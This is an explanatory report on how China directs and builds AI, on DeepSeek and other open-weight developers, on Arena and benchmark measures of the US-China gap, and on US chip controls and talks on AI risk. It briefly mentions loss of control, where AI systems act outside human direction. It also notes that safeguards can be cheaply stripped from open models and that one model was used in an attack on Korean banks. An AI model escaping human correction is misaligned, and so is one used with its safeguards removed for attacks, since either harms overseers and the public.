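# AI in China and the prospects for US-China coordination on AI risk

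## Who directs and who builds AI in China

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In China the Communist Party sets the direction, the government turns it into plans and rules, and companies build most of the systems. In 2026 the two governments opened talks on AI and agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. How far such arrangements can go depends partly on who takes part. In both capitals, the people with the power to regulate advanced AI tend not to be the ones who know how to test it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

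A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its maker cannot recall it. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Export controls are the US rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain chips, chipmaking tools and computing services to China.

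### The Party, the ministries and the army

The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the government, but the ruling party's central commissions rank above the ministries. The China analyst Matt Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the ministries and agencies at the bottom have issued almost all of the country's AI regulations. The bodies above them give political direction and approval but seldom deal with the details. But the Party holds the real power, which it exercises through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside state bodies. The table shows how these bodies divide the work, according to Sheehan and the Asia Society.

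| Body | Its work on AI | Main kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | Issues the national AI plans | Sets policy |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of public AI services | Regulates |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates the ministries; plans computing infrastructure | Coordinates and funds |
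| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans research and advises the top leaders | Funds |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry; co-signs the CAC's rules; oversees test and standards bodies such as the research institute CAICT | Promotes and regulates |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices network security and cybercrime | Enforces |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Advises and enforces, mostly out of sight |
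| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI diplomacy | Negotiates |
| Ministry of Commerce | Administers China's own export controls; takes part in trade talks | Negotiates and controls trade |
| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces and their technology programmes | Directs military use |

The CAC is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps to explain why the agency spent most of the past five years testing AI models for politically unwelcome content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged the CAC the clear leader in AI governance but thought its position might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content. That has not happened so far. Over roughly the last two years, the CAC and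 its subordinate bodies have themselves moved beyond online content to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

The NDRC has gained the most influence over AI policy since 2023. It is an economic planning agency whose earlier work on AI was largely building out computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT's debut revealed an alarming gap with the United States, China's leaders apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, though nobody announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a working group for this purpose but could not confirm it. Two visible signs of the NDRC's larger role are that it has been the second signatory of key regulations since mid-2023 and that it is now formally responsible for carrying out the main plan for spreading AI through the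 economy. It also has important ties to He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with Washington. He Lifeng ran the NDRC until 2022, and his protégé runs it today.

The science ministry, by contrast, has moved out of regulation and closer to the Party. A 2023 reorganisation made it the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. The ministry still funds major national research projects.

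Outsiders know least about the security services and the army. Since 2018 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen to find commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The Asia Society infers from open records that these groups have kept working through the recent purges of officers. This gives the army a way to follow frontier AI and report on it to the leadership separately from the civilian ministries.

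China has not settled which ministry negotiates with other countries on AI. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation at a first round of AI talks in 2024, and its arms control department now coordinates AI policy within the ministry. But the ministry cannot give orders to the NDRC, the CAC or the army. When talks resumed in September 2026, they were part of the US-China economic and trade consultations, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials in that channel, which also handles tariffs and investment, have influence with the leaders but little experience of testing models.

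### What the plans ask for

China began national planning for AI about a decade ago. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an early example from May 2016, when the NDRC, the CAC and the two technology ministries jointly issued a three-year plan to encourage an AI industry. The State Council followed in 2017 with the New Generation AI Development Plan, best known for its goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry probably wrote that plan, and it led the implementation.

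Current policy emphasizes using AI more than inventing it. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI Plus" initiative, which directs every province and ministry to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The initiative calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered what the State Council calls an intelligent economy and society by 2035. The percentage targets are less exact than they look, because the State Council did not define the penetration rate. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so ordinary consumer upgrades could account for much of the progress towards the targets.

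The same document promises public money, long-term investment capital and government purchasing, and it tells officials to tolerate trial and error. It addresses risk briefly, citing opaque models, hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and biased algorithms, and orders work on systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

China's legislature then wrote much of this into the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which it passed on 12 March 2026. The plan includes a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make the country a leader in AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the AI chapters start with supply. The state will build up national computing hubs, study the feasibility of very large computing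 clusters and develop hardware and software that do not depend on other countries. The next chapter covers applying AI across the economy, and the one after that covers rules, including algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management over a system's whole life.

Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years, so analysts read small changes in them closely. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) observes that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the new one concentrates on putting it to use. The new plan also contains the first mention of artificial general intelligence in a major national policy document since 2023. American readers could easily make too much of this, because the plan refers only to "exploring pathways" in part of one sentence, and the Chinese term can equally mean "general AI", which doesn't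 imply a machine that matches people at everything. The plan covers safety in more detail than its predecessor, but its only examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

The NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, has cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, doubts that embracing AI so fully guarantees success. The five-year plan itself lends her some support, since its drafters concede that domestic demand is sluggish while supply is strong. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found the same problem among AI companies at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai each July. Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video, but text and general assistants bring in little revenue at home. It is harder for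 Beijing to get businesses and households to pay for AI than to order its own agencies to adopt it.

### From the State Council to a robot maker

The spread of AI through industry, and of robots in particular, shows how Beijing's aims become funded projects. The AI Plus document gives only general instructions, telling firms to use AI at every stage from design to operation and listing intelligent robots among the products to develop. The State Council put the NDRC in overall charge and left each ministry and region to adapt the policy to its own conditions.

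Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration produced one for energy, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). In January 2026, MIIT and seven other bodies published one for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which sets numerical targets for 2027. Manufacturers are to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and the country is to have 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications that others can copy. For humanoid robots, MIIT wants training grounds, model production lines and early use in ordinary factories.

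The main text sets no budget for any of this. It tells officials to draw on existing funding channels and on a National AI Industry Investment Fund, which should attract outside capital. State-owned companies are to open their plants to large-scale trials. MIIT also encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower companies' costs of developing and using AI.

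Cities have their own reasons to take up the policy. Graylin and colleagues report that local governments offer AI firms office space, faster logistics, some computing and telecom capacity, and introductions to city and provincial leaders. Many regard the introductions as the most valuable help. Superiors assess those leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, and a promising robot company helps with at least three of the four. Many cities have therefore chosen to support such companies, and the 2026 conference in Shanghai had more than 200 robotics exhibitors. Participants called the result "involution", the Chinese expression for exhausting competition among too many similar rivals, and expected a shake-out within one to two years. MIIT had warned against such competition in its January document.

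Graylin and colleagues use Unitree as their reference point in robotics, though they describe local support in general terms and do not trace any payment to the company. Unitree makes its own components and is, by their account, the only Chinese firm that can already ship robots worldwide with spare parts and support. Its volume in 2025 was 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids and 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots. Unitree is a leading supplier of the machines meant to automate Chinese factories, but workers still do about 80 per cent of its own assembly by hand, which it finds good enough for the numbers it sells.

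### The builders and their money

Several kinds of organisation build AI in China. Large internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu develop models alongside their other businesses. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax depend on the success of their models, and several of them release open weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government support, trains models and runs one of the country's most advanced systems for testing them. Universities, especially Tsinghua, supply research and policy advice. Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and MetaX design AI chips, SMIC manufactures advanced chips, and CXMT makes memory. American export controls nonetheless leave all the model developers short of the best hardware. The field is shrinking as weaker competitors drop out. Over 100 models were on show at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, and far fewer in 2026.

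These companies raise money from customers, stock markets and the state, in widely varying proportions. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign customers provide a growing share of the laboratories' revenue, since domestic sales of text models are weak. Shanghai's STAR Market allows companies to list before they make a profit, though investors there value them well below comparable firms abroad, and Hong Kong gives access to foreign capital. The five-year plan adds larger tax deductions for research, a national venture capital fund and easier bond issues for technology firms. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups. DeepSeek is already partly state-owned, and Graylin and colleagues think its value depends partly on an expectation of state support. Firms planning to expand overseas often resist such offers, because a government shareholder can become a liability with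 foreign customers and regulators. This concern will grow if Chinese developers come to depend more on sales abroad.

### Anquan and the risks usually called shared

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies and disorder), which complicates any conversation between the two countries about AI safety. Translators have to choose one or print both. In the AI Plus document, a single passage on *anquan* covers accidents at work, disaster rescue, policing and "maintaining and shaping national security". So when an American official hears a proposal to cooperate on AI *anquan*, the proposal may be about public order.

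Observers disagree about how far the word's meaning is shifting. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin that in practice the word means security and control of information. He found that companies gave almost no priority to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking since the year before and called Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. The two accounts can be largely reconciled because Graylin was reporting mainly on regulators and commercial developers, and Triolo on research institutes that test models and study extreme risks. The institutes have clearly taken up the subject, but it is less certain that they can persuade regulators to do the same.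 Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has any legal authority to examine a company's model before release.

Lists of risks common to China and the United States usually include loss of control and three other dangers. Criminals or terrorists could misuse AI, for instance to make a biological or chemical weapon. Cyberattacks could use AI to find and exploit flaws in software. An AI system in a weapon or a military command centre could accidentally start or widen a clash that neither government intended.

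Misuse by outsiders is the easiest of these to discuss, since neither government gains if a terrorist group acquires the ability to make a weapon. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it first after the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi, when he spoke of making sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Cyberattacks are harder to discuss. Both governments recognise the threat, and the Asia Society expects talks to begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse, reaching loss of control only in the most optimistic case. But Washington accuses China of breaking into American critical infrastructure, and officials cannot easily share defences with the government they suspect of the attacks. The Asia Society therefore thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse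 may be a more workable place to start.

### The American side

The Treasury leads the US side of talks with China about AI because they grew out of trade negotiations with Beijing that Trump had assigned to Treasury Secretary Bessent. In July 2026 Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would head the American delegation. The Treasury has seldom played a large part in AI policy, and his own staff is small, so he must rely on other agencies for technical knowledge.

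The Department of Commerce holds much of that knowledge, but it has two conflicting roles. It administers the export controls that Chinese officials and companies resent, and it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, but these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release.

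CAISI's position inside the government has also been unsteady. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, for secret tests of their cyber abilities. National security agencies lead those tests and CAISI assists. Also in June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. Nuclear risks fall to the Department of Energy, whose nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since April 2024.

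China has no exact counterpart to CAISI, but the nearest in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to Sheehan, it began as a way to qualify for a new international network of AI safety institutes, which was due to meet in late 2024. Foreign contacts had told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese agencies competed to own the new body, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of its members do testing, but the association itself does not. The Asia Society found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

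## DeepSeek and the Chinese companies that release open models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, makes the Chinese models best known abroad. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's early research, and DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026.

In June 2026, DeepSeek was about to raise around 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL* (2026). China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that Liang himself put in roughly 20 billion yuan. Tencent added about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and the national AI investment fund a smaller amount.

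DeepSeek raised a second round of funding in the autumn. Company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that Tencent and CATL led again, joined by the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom. The new investors hold 17.3 per cent of the company, which is valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). This implies a round of about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion that Chinese media had reported, though DeepSeek has not published a figure. The company is preparing to list in Shanghai.

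### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek became famous for two models: V3, a general-purpose model released on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 to do this mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. The first version, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers therefore started again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

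R1's release frightened investors, who had assumed that building such a model required very large spending. Major American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

In its later releases, DeepSeek concentrated on making models cheaper to run. It released V3.2 in December 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026. V4 can handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. DeepSeek-AI calculates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that at that length the larger version, V4-Pro, needs only 27 per cent as much computation per token as V3.2. In September the company replaced V4-Pro with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) described as better, faster and cheaper.

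DeepSeek's newest model is an update to V4.1-Flash, dated 17 October. The company promised stronger benchmark results and shorter outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). DeepSeek (2025) lists only one later release on its site, a set of tools for app developers dated 13 November.

### Mixture-of-experts and the $5.6 million figure

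All these models use a design called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small networks, the experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest scorers run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting higher scorers more heavily. In V4.1-Flash, the router picks 6 of 384 experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

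V3 shows how much computation this saves. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion (5.5 per cent) are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 18 times as much computation. The design does not save memory, because the chips must still hold all the parameters. It also works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, since the chips that hold the others then stand idle. DeepSeek-AI addressed this by slightly raising the selection scores of underused experts during training and lowering those of overloaded ones (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). V4.1-Flash uses an even smaller share of its parameters. It has 552 billion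 but uses only 8 billion to read each token of input and 16 billion to write each token of output.

The same technical report contains the most quoted number in Chinese AI. DeepSeek-AI counted 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text that V3 can handle, and 5,000 for later tuning. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the sum is:

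2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

An outside estimate supports the reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million for a model of V3's size and design.

But $5.6 million is the cost of one successful training run, far less than DeepSeek had to spend to be able to make that run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and treats the chips as rented. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $61 million to buy at an illustrative $30,000 each. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-type model, whose training cost is apparently not in the total. Comparing $5.6 million with an American laboratory's yearly budget therefore exaggerates the Chinese advantage, although V3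 was cheap to train for a model of its ability.

### The rivals

Among DeepSeek's competitors, the large internet companies can fund AI from their other businesses, while the start-ups need investors. Two of these start-ups, Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) and MiniMax, raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Main source of money | Openness | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, then Tencent, CATL and others, including state-owned firms | Releases its main models openly | V4.1-Flash (October 2026 update) |
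| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Many open models, some closed | Qwen family |
| ByteDance | Advertising and apps such as Douyin | Leading models closed | Dola-Seed-2.0 (early 2026) |
| Tencent | WeChat, games and cloud computing | Some open models | Hunyuan family |
| Moonshot | Private investors | Open K2 series | Kimi K3 (by September 2026) |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong share listing | Open GLM-5 series | GLM-5.3 (by September 2026) |
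| MiniMax | Hong Kong share listing | Several open models | M series |

Some of the companies in the table have financial ties. Tencent, for example, builds its own models and is also one of DeepSeek's largest outside shareholders. The companies still compete fiercely on price and ability. In September, DeepSeek claimed that V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several tests of coding and agent work, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). It cut its prices at the same time.

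### Why they publish weights, and who is holding back

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give away expensive models. Their domestic customers pay little for text models, so they need customers abroad, and a foreign company may not want to send its data to a server in China. With open weights, it can run the model on its own machines. Other firms can also supply the chips to run the model, which helps a developer that is short of them. The developer can still charge for access through its own servers.

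At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, laboratory heads told Alvin Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, he concluded that the models were open more for business reasons than for political ones.

Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, see a state strategy instead. In their November 2026 report for the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, they point out that the State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning making foreign users dependent. They argue that state funds and subsidised compute let developers bear heavy losses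 while they win customers.

These explanations are compatible. Beijing can encourage a practice that companies would have chosen anyway, and subsidies make that practice easier to sustain. The difference would matter if releasing open models stopped being good for business. A company acting for commercial reasons would then close its models, while one serving a state strategy might keep them open at a loss.

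Some Chinese companies have already begun to restrict access to their models. The highest-rated Chinese model in Stanford HAI's March 2026 figures was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, which is closed. The highest-rated open model, Zhipu's GLM-5, scored ten points lower. Alibaba has also kept some of its models closed, which laboratory heads described to Graylin as a business decision. The House chairs say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. DeepSeek, by contrast, told Graylin's group it intended to stay open, and it published V4.1-Flash's weights in September.

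The government may yet impose its own limits. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to the country's best models. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought commentators had overreacted, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. Others they trust suspect the draft's real purpose is to stop sales of Chinese start-ups to foreign buyers. Even so, the proposal would give Beijing an approval procedure that it could later tighten.

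### How far behind the Americans?

The most quoted measure of the gap comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, as Stanford HAI recorded, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stood at 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 at 1,464. On this scale, a lead of *d* points gives the leader an expected share of wins of:

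P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With *d* = 39, P is about 0.56, so voters would prefer the American model in about 56 comparisons out of 100. Stanford HAI also expressed the gap as 2.7 per cent and judged it "effectively closed". The percentage is a poor summary because the rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage would fall, but the expected result of every comparison would stay the same.

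The gap narrowed further in later Arena figures. By mid-May 2026 the American lead was 29 points, which implies that the top American model would win about 54 of 100 comparisons with the top Chinese model, by then Baidu's Ernie 5.1. In September American models held the first six places, and seven or eight of the top 20 models were Chinese, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Chinese models were also close behind in coding. A version of V4-Flash that DeepSeek released at the end of July entered Arena's web-development ranking in seventh place, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

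Estimates in months make the American lead look larger. DeepSeek-AI itself put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In January 2026 the group used the index to calculate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

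The House chairs argue that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to lag American ones by six months in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a lag of about five months. It is more worrying that anyone can download Zhipu's model, while access to the American one was restricted.

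These measures disagree partly because they test different things. Arena voters mostly judge single answers, and once two models both answer well, style and luck decide many votes. Long coding or research tasks leave more room for the stronger model to do better. The measures also express the gap in different units, points or months, and if progress speeds up, a lag that stays at six months represents a growing difference in ability.

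The scores also have flaws. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can improve their Arena rankings by testing several private versions and by training on Arena-style data. Benchmark questions can leak into training data, and developers often report better results than outside testers get. Public rankings cannot include models that American companies have not released.

Arena is therefore a fair guide to which chatbot ordinary users prefer, but the lag in months between American and Chinese models is more informative about dangerous abilities. On current evidence, an ability that first appears in an American model will probably reach a Chinese one within about half a year. The lag could be much shorter or longer for particular skills. It may also change over time, because the supply of chips is unlikely to stay constant, and so is the copying of American models, which the two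 governments dispute.

### Chinese models in foreign products

Chinese developers lead by some measures of popularity, as distinct from ability. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, American models handled 76 per cent of traffic in September 2025. A year later, according to Huxiu, Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens a week, about three times the American total. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

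The House chairs found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on the largest website for open models. Downloads are another imperfect measure, since one copy can serve millions of people or none. The best American open model ranked tenth in the ranking the chairs consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairs opened their inquiry in April 2026 and used three American companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed:

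- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs.

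The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents American firms as having to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

The chairs fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar gear. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. They also want a record of which models each product contains, and public support for American open models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, backed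 their diagnosis in comments for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) and predicted that companies would always put a lower upfront cost ahead of security.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months but that it could move most other uses almost at once. That is much easier than replacing Huawei equipment on phone masts. A model on an American server also sends nothing to China unless someone connects it to do so. The chairs make a stronger case about hidden origins. Developers can rename and retrain a model and pass it on inside other products, and the Cursor case shows that even a well-known model can go unrecognised. Researchers cited in the report also found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive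 subjects, a fault that ordinary testing could miss.

The US government has begun to act on such concerns. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert could not tell how the order would apply to models that other companies built from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs.

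Chinese models have nevertheless attracted commercial interest. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026) noted in November that Apple has agreed to build Qwen into Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, although earlier reports concerned only devices in China.

### What neither government can recall

Developers keep little control over an open model once people have downloaded it. In September, DeepSeek stopped offering V4-Pro and redirected its customers to V4.1-Flash, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro can still use it. No order from Beijing or Washington would remove those copies. Users can also strip out a model's safeguards, which the House chairs said would take a few thousand dollars in compute for Zhipu's model.

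The chairs cite South Korea as a warning. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If South Korea had asked China for help, Chinese officials could have pursued the attacker or put pressure on DeepSeek, but they could not have switched off a copy of the model running on someone else's computer.

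Nobody can recall an open model once it is published, so an agreement between the two governments would have to take effect before publication. Afterwards they could still warn each other, repair vulnerable software and pursue the people responsible. Restraint by one country would also help only briefly. If an American company withholds a dangerous model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one five months later, defenders gain five months to prepare. American open releases create the same problem for Beijing. The Commerce Ministry's proposal would at least require an official check before publication, but automatic approval for open-source technology would exempt open models from that check.

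Open weights make one part of coordination easier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could test Zhipu's model without asking Zhipu or Beijing for permission, and ranked it the most capable open model for cyber operations. Chinese testers do not have access to the weights of the leading American models, which are closed.

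## US chip controls and the dispute over copied models

Most advanced AI runs on chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Since October 2022, the United States has used its position in this supply chain to limit how much compute Chinese developers can get. American agencies now accuse those developers of making up the shortfall by copying American models. Both disputes continued during the 2026 talks on AI risk, but the two governments kept them off the agenda.

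### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the multiplication makes different formats comparable. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise build a powerful system from many small chips that each fell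 below 4,800.

Since December 2024, the bureau has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. To generate each token, a processor must read the model's active parameters from memory, and it often spends longer waiting for them than calculating. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait.

The controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. The finest circuits require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. Washington restricted a much wider range of equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023.

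The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology firms, who feared that American companies would be "tied up chasing ownership records". The bureau suspended the extension that November as part of a trade truce with China.

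### From the first ban to the H200

For three years, Nvidia designed chips to comply with US export rules, which the government then changed. The original 2022 limits applied only to chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, bringing the H800 under the limits. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of just under 2,400. The H20 is poor for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it runs trained models well.

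In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule would also have controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration abandoned it in May. According to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, officials objected that the rule burdened industry, offended countries in the second tier and "stifled American innovation".

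Trump's own policy on chips for China changed direction within months. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 per cent. The bureau's conditions, published in January 2026, included testing by an outside laboratory and a cap on sales at half the maker's US volume. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

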